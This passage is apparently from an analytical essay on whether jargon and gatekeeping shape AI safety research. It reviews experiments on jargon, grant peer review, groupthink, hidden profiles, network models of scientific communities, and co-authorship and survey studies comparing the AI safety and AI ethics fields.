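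They also found that researchers in most fields use less jargon in general journals such as *Nature* than in their own field's journals. Computer scientists cut back more than biologists or medical researchers, which suggests they can do without much of their specialist vocabulary.

### Low status and the use of jargon

Research by Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky (2020) suggests that people trying to enter a field contribute to its jargon, along with insiders. In the titles of about 64,000 American dissertations, authors from lower-ranked universities used more jargon than those from higher-ranked ones. Since those universities may also differ in the subjects their students choose, the team ran experiments that made people feel higher or lower in status. The people who felt lower used more jargon, apparently because they cared more about how the audience would judge them and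 less about being clear. Brown (2021), in *Global and Local Status Threats Both Lead to Increased Jargon Use*, added seven years of poster titles from a large academic conference and found that belonging to a low-status group and having a low position within the group each predicted more jargon.

Whether the tactic works is less certain. Matthew Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, asked whether audiences see through it. The lead author told Columbia Business School that in other research by the team, people were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them. Cohn's informal trial of plain English suggests that jargon does work, since the strategists took her seriously only once she used their terms. Either way, a paper full of jargon may come from a newcomer with little power to exclude anyone, so the amount of jargon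 in a field's papers is a poor measure of its gatekeeping.

### What a shared term saves

The benefits of jargon are easy to see when people have to invent their own. *Team talk* (Burt and Reagans, 2022) describes an experiment by Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer in which pairs of students looked at the same 16 photographs of offices. One student described eight of them in order, and the other had to pick them out. Pairs took an average of 249 seconds in the first round and 48 in the twentieth. By then the students had replaced long descriptions with short labels. One pair called a photograph of three people looking at charts "PowerPoint".

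In Weber and Camerer's experiment, different pairs gave the same picture different labels, such as "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". When members of different pairs were combined, the next round took 271 per cent more time than the one before. Teams of three that had worked together from the start did as well as pairs, so the extra person did not cause the delay. The labels that had helped each pair work quickly now slowed the combined teams. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics who tried to merge their catalogues of risks might have similar trouble with the terms "sycophancy" and "emotional over-reliance".

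*Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* (Reagans, Burt and Liu, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 465 people in 93 teams of five. Each member saw five abstract shapes, and the team had to work out which shape they all had. In the first round, the median team needed about nine minutes and a hundred messages. Teams that reached the fifteenth round needed little more than a minute and about 35 messages. A team might first describe a shape as rabbit-like ears on a square head on a triangle, and later call it "bunny".

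Jargon was also associated with fewer mistakes. Among teams whose members did not yet describe the shapes in similar ways, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in jargon was associated with up to 0.77 more correct answers out of five. Once a team had a well-developed shared language, more jargon made no difference, largely because nearly everyone was already right. Reagans and colleagues did not assign teams to use more or less jargon, so better teams may simply have developed it sooner. They also measured jargon crudely, as the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the messages. Only about a fifth of the teams finished all 15 rounds.

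Even specialists can find short forms ambiguous. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* mentions that "UA" has 18 meanings in medicine. The shape teams had a further advantage over a research field, because the experimenters had already chosen the question and told them after every round whether they were right.

### An experiment on questions

These studies measure whether people read on, feel entitled to speak, cite a paper or finish a task quickly, but not which questions a field goes on to ask. None of the experiments used AI risk vocabulary. The reading experiments also tested laypeople, while the criticism of AI safety is about people who know its language well. The best evidence here on fluent speakers comes from fieldwork. Burt and Reagans quote the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA before the *Challenger* disaster, where the engineers' routine language "did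 not lend itself to sending signals of potential danger".

An experiment could test the charge more directly. Researchers would recruit about 600 graduate students in computing, law and social science who had never worked on AI risk, and have them write down the questions they would want to investigate after reading a short news report about a case like that of Allan Brooks. The students would then spend several weeks studying the case from one of four sets of materials, assigned at random:

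| | A few measured features of the chatbot | The same features, plus the user, his family and the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical terms** | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| **Plain words** | Set 3 | Set 4 |

Afterwards they would write a new list of questions and choose one to develop for a small grant. An editor would rewrite every question in plain English so that the judges could not tell which materials its author had studied. The judges would then classify each question by what it would measure, whom it would study and who could act on the answer. Comparing the rows would show the effect of jargon, and comparing the columns would show the effect of abstraction. Existing experiments do not separate these effects.

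If 30 per cent of students given the plain materials asked who should be held responsible for the harm, but only 20 per cent of those given the technical materials did, the experiment would need about 300 students in each group to have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should also count the questions that only students given the technical materials asked, because precise vocabulary may prompt some questions as well as discourage others.

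Even a clear result would leave out much of what Cohn described, because students in an experiment have no career in the field to protect and no group of insiders they hope to join. The researchers could partly address this by adding groups who study the same materials alongside established specialists, and by asking everyone for a new list a year later.

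## Experiments and models of expert review and group judgement

Unlike the readers in the jargon experiments, grant reviewers have power over other people's research. Economists have studied how reviewers use that power. Most of this work is about medicine, where funders keep good records and later publications show what became of each project.

### Novel proposals and close reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 short proposals. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's most accomplished researchers, some of whom had never published on the subject, and gave each one fifteen randomly chosen proposals. The reviewers worked alone and scored each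 proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large gap given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness itself caused the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry fits the results less well, since reviewers guarding their territory should have been especially hard on the very closest proposals, or on novel ones in their own area, and they weren't especially hard on either.

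Novelty was measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel, but a straight line summarizes the pattern poorly because a little novelty raised scores and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on closeness because nobody can assign novelty at random, the estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and highly novel ideas may really be worse on average.

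Reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores, and did so about equally whether their own expertise was close to the proposal's topic or far from it. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone would have moved proposals by an average of about 32 places. Inviting reviewers from a neighbouring specialty would therefore change which proposals win, but it might not help the most unusual ones. All the reviewers were medical researchers, so the experiment cannot show how a lawyer or a patient would have scored the same ideas.

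Letting reviewers see one another's scores may disadvantage proposals that divide opinion. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 reviewers from seven universities evaluated 97 projects and then saw other reviewers' scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones.

### Favouritism and knowledge

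In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds more biomedical research than any other organisation. Committees of about thirty scientists score its grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they had not would confuse favouritism with merit. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Some of those reviewers were permanent members, who serve four-year terms and do most of the initial scoring, and others were temporary members with less influence. If two applicants had each been cited by one reviewer, one permanent and the other temporary, any difference in their chances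 should come from the reviewers' difference in influence. Li estimated the quality of each application, funded or not, by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic at about that time.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an earlier draft of the study, gives detailed figures for 93,558 applications. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, against an average chance of 21.4 per cent. About 0.5 points of this had nothing to do with the quality of the application. That had the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

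The same reviewers were also better judges of these applicants' work. Ordinarily, an application whose research went on to earn 100 more citations was 0.67 percentage points more likely to win funding, but the increase was 1.09 points if a permanent member had cited the applicant. Favouritism helped good and poor applicants alike, while the reviewer's knowledge helped only the good ones, because it also made poor work easier to recognise.

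A funder that excludes reviewers with close ties to applicants loses their expertise along with their bias. In the draft, Li calculated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants with these ties as if they had none. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have earned two to three per cent fewer citations. The published article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

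A margin this narrow could easily disappear with another measure of quality. Citations come largely from researchers already in the field, who may be slow to cite work on a question they had not been asking. The data also don't include people who never applied. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li imagined a minority student, or one at a rural institution, who sees that a field is "very clubby" and decides not to enter it.

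Reviewers' scores help predict how often research will be cited. In *How Effective is Peer Review?*, a 2015 talk to the NIH, Li reported that among similar applicants, a score one standard deviation better predicted 16 per cent more citations. According to Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, the sample was 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008. Because it included only funded applications, the result cannot show how many good proposals the committees turned down. Committees also differed widely. In the 2013 draft, between a quarter and a third of them were less likely to fund an application the more citations its research would later earn.

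Li's finding that closeness helps an applicant seems to contradict the harshness that Boudreau and colleagues observed. They suggest several possible reasons, including that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them as a group. Reviewers may be hard on work in their own area when it is anonymous and generous when it comes from someone whose research they use. If so, hiding names would remove some of the favouritism but not the penalty for novelty, which appeared in an experiment that already hid names.

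### When an eminent scientist dies

Gatekeeping may also deter people from entering a field at all, which studies of submitted proposals cannot detect. To look for this effect, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

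After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6 per cent, and within five years this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Most of these newcomers came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and few had been the star's competitors. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top one per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

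Direct gatekeeping by the stars cannot explain the pattern, because in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. In line with this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited star.

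When a much-cited researcher dies, their collaborators may keep some outsiders from entering the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues measured how cliquish subfields were, meaning how often their researchers collaborated within the same small circles. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent in the less cliquish subfields and about 7 per cent in the more cliquish ones. Entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the gap between the two groups could be due to chance and cliquish subfields may differ in other ways.

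The newcomers mostly did not bring new questions. Their papers were close to the subject of the star's work but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing published in the subfield. The study is therefore good evidence that a dominant scientist can narrow the range of approaches to a question, but much weaker evidence about questions that go unasked.

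Science as a whole may not have benefited, either. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping might help a very young field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. They warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

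### Groupthink

Irving Janis introduced his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain why capable advisers make terrible decisions. His cases included the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He thought the main cause was cohesion, because people who value their place in a group do not want to spoil its agreement. In his theory, groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outside opinion, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader announces a preference early, it has no methodical way to compare options, and a threat puts it under stress. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. They consider few alternatives and do not look hard for the risks of the one they prefer.

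Much of this matches Cohn's description of nuclear strategists, and the social ties among AI safety researchers would count as a warning sign under Janis's theory. But Janis developed the theory from historical cases whose outcomes he already knew. A historian who knows that a decision failed can easily blame the group's friendliness, and may overlook equally friendly groups that decided well. Janis did compare the failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew those outcomes too.

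Groupthink theory quickly became famous, but few researchers tested it. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, fewer than two dozen studies examined the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) described the evidence as "at best, mixed". Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Aldag and Fuller compared groupthink with Maslow's hierarchy of needs, another theory that became popular without gaining much empirical support. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was kinder and thought the theory had at least been a useful source of ideas.

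In one laboratory test, reported in *Groupthink* in 1984, Callaway and Esser varied how cohesive groups were and whether they had an adequate procedure for reaching a decision. Groups of intermediate cohesion decided best. Highly cohesive groups without an adequate procedure tended to decide worst, and their members disagreed little. This evidence is limited because the results appeared only after the researchers had redrawn the categories of cohesion. If the results are right, a close-knit group may be able to avoid poor decisions by adopting a better procedure, without becoming less friendly.

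Given this record, a critic who calls a field a case of groupthink, as Lewis did with the engineers who ignored fire damage, is describing its behavior more than explaining it.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have much stronger evidence for a different failure, in which a group discusses what all its members know and neglects what only one of them knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated it in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate was better than the others, with eight good points and four bad ones. When every student read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose this candidate.

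In another version, each student read about all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each had a different two. Each student therefore saw twice as many faults as merits, though pooling what they knew would have shown the reverse. Only 24 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member alone has all the information.

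Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance, because it fails to come up only if all four leave it out (0.7⁴, or 24 per cent). In a group of ten, a fact that everyone knows would have a 97 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to one member would still have a 30 per cent chance. People also tend to arrive with a preference based on the facts they have, and may discount a new fact that conflicts with it.

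Later experiments have confirmed the effect. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more of their shared information than their unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about one-eighth as likely to find the right answer as groups whose members had all the information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions.

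These experiments suggest that adding one lawyer or social worker to a committee of machine-learning researchers may change little, even if nobody is hostile, because groups tend to neglect knowledge that only one member has. But most of the experiments lasted for one short meeting, with a right answer that the experimenter had chosen. In a research field, someone can publish a fact that others don't know, and they have years to notice it.

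### When everyone hears everyone

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing all results promptly can sometimes do harm. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal in which scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every scientist tries the method they think is better, tells certain colleagues the results, and updates on what those colleagues report. Scientists learn about the new method only while they, or colleagues who report to them, are using it.

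Three scientists, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are choosing between an old method and a new one. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds either 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 60. Ana starts out 55 per cent confident that the new method is better, Ben 60 per cent and Chloe 80 per cent, so all three use it, for ten trials each. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

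Ana and Chloe each get five successes and five failures, which cancel out. Ben is unlucky and gets three successes and seven failures. A result this bad or worse happens about one time in eighteen. His four extra failures divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about five.

If all three hear from each other, Ben's bad luck lowers Ana's confidence in the new method to 19 per cent, Ben's to 23 and Chloe's to 44. They all go back to the old method, which is worse, and use it for ever because nobody is testing the new one and no further evidence can correct the mistake.

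Now suppose that Ana talks to both of the others, but Ben and Chloe do not talk to each other. Chloe never hears about Ben's results and keeps using the new method. If every later set of ten trials gives the expected six successes, their confidence changes as follows:

| Confidence in the new method | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 19% | 23% | 80% |
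| After round 2 | 35% | 23% | 90% |
| After round 3 | 55% | 23% | 95% |
| After round 4 | 86% | 40% | 99% |
| After round 5 | 97% | 60% | over 99% |

Ana returns to the new method in round 4 after seeing Chloe's results, and Ben then returns after seeing Ana's. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often than fully connected ones, but took longer. The delay matters if patients are waiting for the better treatment.

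In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman used research on stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but in 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubbornness can take the place of isolation, because if scientists start with strong opinions, some will keep testing an unpopular method even though they hear every bad result. But scientists who are both stubborn and isolated do badly because they may never agree.

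Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, which in the model means few scientists, few trials, and one method only slightly better than the other. Otherwise, fully connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

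If the three scientists run ten trials each, there is about a 10 per cent chance that their pooled results will contain more failures than successes even though the new method is better. With 100 trials each, the chance falls to about one in 5,000, which makes a misleading first round so unlikely that withholding results from Chloe would serve no purpose.

A different kind of model shows a similar trade-off. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers who make a series of yes-or-no decisions about how to run a project, where the best choice on one decision can depend on the others. Researchers who copied successful colleagues more often improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. When the simulated researchers could also consult an AI system that recommended the same practices to everyone, it helped only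 if the problem divided into fairly separate parts and they used the system in moderation. Otherwise they settled too early on similar approaches. Advice fitted to each researcher's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions. A community can thus lose variety because its members all consult the same adviser, even if they rarely talk to one another.

### A small field and its funders

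Some problems in AI safety are hard in the sense that Rosenstock and her colleagues describe. Suppose one safeguard fails in one conversation out of 1,000 and another fails in one out of 2,000. If a laboratory tests each on 1,000 conversations, the better safeguard will show more failures than the worse one about 18 per cent of the time. A close community that hears about such a test within days could abandon the better safeguard too soon. If the laboratory can cheaply run a million conversations, this danger almost disappears and fast sharing is plainly better. The model therefore supports a worry about topics on which few people work and evidence is scarce, but not a general complaint that AI safety researchers talk to one another too much.

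Grant-making in the field resembles Li's committees more than the anonymous reviews at the medical school, because funders often know the applicants. Her results suggest that these funders both favour people they know and judge them more accurately, so a rule against funding acquaintances could lead to worse choices. The size of the effect may differ, though, because an NIH committee averages the votes of all its members, while at Coefficient Giving one approver is usually enough.

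Letting one reviewer decide can help an unusual proposal. Suppose four reviewers score a strange idea 9, 9, 3 and 3, and all give a conventional one 7. The conventional idea has the higher average, 7 to 6, but if one of the four is picked at random to decide alone, the strange idea wins half the time. However, a lone reviewer's favouritism is not offset by anyone else's scores.

All these studies start from options somebody had already put forward, whether two methods, three candidates or 150 proposals. They show how a group can reject or abandon an option, so gatekeeping might explain why a field neglected a question. They provide little evidence about questions nobody proposed. Azoulay and colleagues come closest to studying such questions, since they detected papers that outsiders had held back from writing.

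Zollman's model also leaves out funding. Chloe rescues the new method because she can keep testing it without anyone's permission. Suppose instead that a single funder pays all three scientists, hears all their results and starts out as confident as Ana. After the first round, the funder's confidence falls to 19 per cent and it stops paying for the new method, so Chloe has to give it up however strongly she believes in it. Keeping Ben and Chloe apart would then achieve nothing. A second funder could keep her work going, but only if it judged the method independently of the first.

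## Publication records and a survey of AI risk researchers

Researchers' connections are usually studied by looking at who has written papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller did this for AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 6,442 about safety or ethics. More than 80 per cent of the collaborations they counted stayed within one of the two fields.

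### Sorting the papers

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test, each list wrongly accepted about half of the unrelated papers, so they also used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and reject papers that were mainly about something else. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions each agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

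Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its total keyword matches. Papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 were "pure" ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. They then scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

This method sorts people by their vocabulary. A paper about chatbots that make false statements counts towards safety if it mentions "honesty" and towards ethics if it mentions "misinformation", so it is hard to tell whether two groups study different things or use different words for the same thing. The safety category is also very broad. Roytburg and Miller told the language model to include work on making advanced systems robust and reliable, which many engineers do without any connection to the community that Ahmed and her colleagues described. They left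 out preprints and forum posts, where that community publishes much of its newest work.

### How much separation would chance produce?

A high share of co-author ties within groups may be very weak evidence that researchers prefer colleagues from their own field. Suppose 70 per cent of authors work on safety, 30 per cent work on ethics, and everyone picks co-authors at random. Both members of a pair will be safety researchers 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and ethics researchers 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so 58 per cent of ties would fall within a group. With a 90 to 10 split, the figure would be 82 per cent.

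Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of ties among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were within safety or within ethics. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 per cent were with another ethics author. Together, these percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 ties were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. Safety authors would then account for about 55 per cent of the ends of all ties, and random pairing would put about 51 per cent of ties within a group, far below the observed figure.

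Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times. They also rewired the ties at random while keeping each author's number of ties the same. Both procedures were very unlikely to produce as much separation as they had observed, so the sizes of the two groups cannot explain it.

The labels and the ties also come from the same papers, a problem these tests do not address. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Ties across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side closer to their work.

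A simple case shows how this inflates the result. Suppose every author writes three papers, chooses the field of each by tossing a coin, and is assigned to whichever field has the majority. Two people have written only one paper together, and it is about safety. Each counts as a safety author unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so each has a three in four chance of being labelled a safety author. Their labels match 62.5 per cent of the time (9/16 + 1/16). Shuffling the labels would give a baseline of 50 per cent, and the extra 12.5 points would look like a preference for one's own field. The inflation would be greater for regular collaborators, who share several papers. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 51 and 83 per cent, but a fairer test would shuffle the subjects of the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

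Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had mixed records, which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement that four out of five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field.

### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of these chains. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results are about authors.

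When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the same measure came to 86.4 per cent, a difference of 1.7 points that is statistically detectable but of little practical importance. The measure is therefore weak evidence that the field depends on a handful of go-betweens. A few people write with a great many others, so most chains between any two groups will pass through them.

The paper calls the connections fragile because the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent of authors falls from 58 per cent to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But 1 per cent of 4,564 authors is about 46, so removing 100 takes out the whole group. The share also fell to zero in the randomised networks.

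The divide looks smaller when measured by the distance between researchers in the co-authorship network. In that network, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers and 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers can reach a slightly larger share of safety researchers than of each other. AI ethics seems to be loosely connected internally as well as separate from AI safety.

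*What Holds AI Safety Together*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students, maps 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners regard as the core of AI safety, so its findings depend as much on that selection as on the statistics. More than 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. Authors with more than one affiliation over the period, often people who moved between universities and companies in mid-career, make up less than a tenth of all authors but over 60 per cent of the most central quarter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most papers, but they are less central than the leading universities because more of their collaboration is internal.

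That fits reports by interviewers and journalists that the field is close-knit. But the students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists by prominent members of the community, and such lists may favour well-connected authors. Commenters objected that 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that the MATS training programme alone had contributed to about 185. The students had posted their list to get such corrections, and they agreed that a larger collection would be an important check.

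### What the two fields write about

People who never write together may still work on the same problems. In a March 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,550 papers, which they sorted into ethics and safety by source instead of by keyword. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Because AI safety has no equivalent conference, the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier review and the websites of 35 research groups and some individuals.

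Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two fields deal with each other. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they decline to discuss the disagreement and say they would rather get on with technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share conferences and divide up the work without asking how the parts fit together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth, "critical bridging", in which people state where they disagree and look for problems to work on together. They did not count how often each occurs, and their map of the literature cannot show that bridging gets better results than coexistence.

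For the map, one of the two read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk, first from a list for its own field and then from the lists for both. A safety paper that received an ethics category, or the reverse, was evidence of overlap. Seven shared concerns stood out, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields often asked different questions about them:

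| Shared concern | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on the explanation? | Can engineers understand, monitor and control what the system does? |
| Poor benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do the tests measure robustness, misuse and loss of control? |
| Data that change over time | Does the system remain fair? | Does the system keep working? |
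| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |

The ethics questions mostly take the affected person as their reference point, in Cohn's sense, while the safety questions mostly take the system. Roytburg and Miller infer from the overlap in themes that the barriers between the fields are more social than intellectual. The table suggests that the fields also differ intellectually, in a way that counting shared topics would not reveal.

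Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision, while safety papers covered systems that improve themselves or collude with one another. Safety researchers almost never used participatory methods, which involve affected people in the research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the texts had become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers had moved towards the ethics average. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both fields also turned to language models in these years, which would make their wording more similar even if their concerns remained different.

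### Why separation is not omission

Co-authorship shows who works with whom, but not which questions they miss. If safety and ethics researchers never wrote together or read each other's work, but between them covered every important risk, the network would show complete separation even though no question was missing. Close collaborators can also miss important questions. American engineers and war planners worked together closely for decades and still left fire out of the damage they calculated. A divided field may even have an advantage if, as in Zollman's model, separate groups keep testing ideas that a united one would drop.

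A map of topics is more relevant, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their categories from the papers themselves, so a question that neither field had asked could not appear on the map. To find such a question, a researcher needs a list of concerns from another source.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) chose which risks to look for partly from lawsuits and from the risks that AI companies rate as high. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with risks in high-stakes use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or legal liability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before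 release. In the last months covered, families were already suing Character.AI over chatbots that they said had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

That is decent evidence that researchers neglected some consequential questions. But it covers only eleven institutions and depends on a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would miss a paper that studied persuasion under another name. Published papers also cannot show what companies investigate privately. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and limited access to records of conversations between users and chatbots, which only the companies hold, and neither explanation has much to do with jargon.

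### Work that researchers value and seldom do

The survey that Bo and colleagues published in August 2026 is more relevant to omitted questions, because they asked researchers about work that might be useful but that the researchers were not doing, namely studying people directly. Of the 93 respondents, 32 did mainly technical research, including alignment, 26 did "sociotechnical" research in areas such as psychology and human–computer interaction, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory.

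Respondents rated how often they did various kinds of research with people, from "never" to "always", and whether they would include each kind in their work if they could, from "definitely not" to "definitely". In every discipline the second rating was higher than the first. Such a gap can easily arise because the two scales differ and because approving of a method is easier than spending months using it. Researchers might report a similar gap for mathematical proofs, but Bo and colleagues did not ask about those.

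Another part of the survey made people compare methods. It described four risks and asked how useful various ways of studying each would be. For human extinction, the options included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems and running computational tests for signs of misaligned values. Bo and colleagues then estimated how much more useful people considered the methods that involved human beings. The advantage was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers than among sociotechnical ones (a coefficient of -0.32, p = .017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two groups really agreed). It was also smaller for risks that respondents considered less severe or further off. Adding up the published coefficients gives these estimates, in points on a five-point scale:

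| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Languages dying out | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers clearly preferred studying people for biased decisions and were close to neutral about two of the other risks, so they were not hostile to such research. The differences between rows are less reliable than those between columns, because each combination of severity and timing had only one example, and the specific options offered may have affected the ratings.

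Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. But 77 of the 93 respondents said they worked in more than one area, which again suggests that the boundaries are easier to cross than the word "divide" implies.

A field's methods limit its questions. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot flatters its user, but it cannot show how three weeks of flattery affected Allan Brooks's sleep or career. If few researchers study people, questions like these will be rare whatever language researchers use. However, the survey covered methods, and it gives no example of a question that a respondent wanted to pursue but dropped.

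The sample probably makes the field look more open than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together. Only seven respondents worked in industry. The 17 interviewees volunteered for a further conversation, and ten had done research with people or something close to it. Bo and colleagues argue that the difference between disciplines is larger than they measured, because the strongest sceptics did not take part. That is plausible, but the same bias would exaggerate the general enthusiasm for such work.

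### Resources or gatekeeping?

Respondents rated lack of time (2.6 out of 4) and lack of funding (2.3) as the biggest barriers, followed by difficulty finding participants (1.8). They gave lower ratings to doubts about whether studies of people suited the research (1.3) and whether the results were robust or useful (1.2). Worries about publication (1.0) and careers (0.93), the items closest to gatekeeping, rated lower still.

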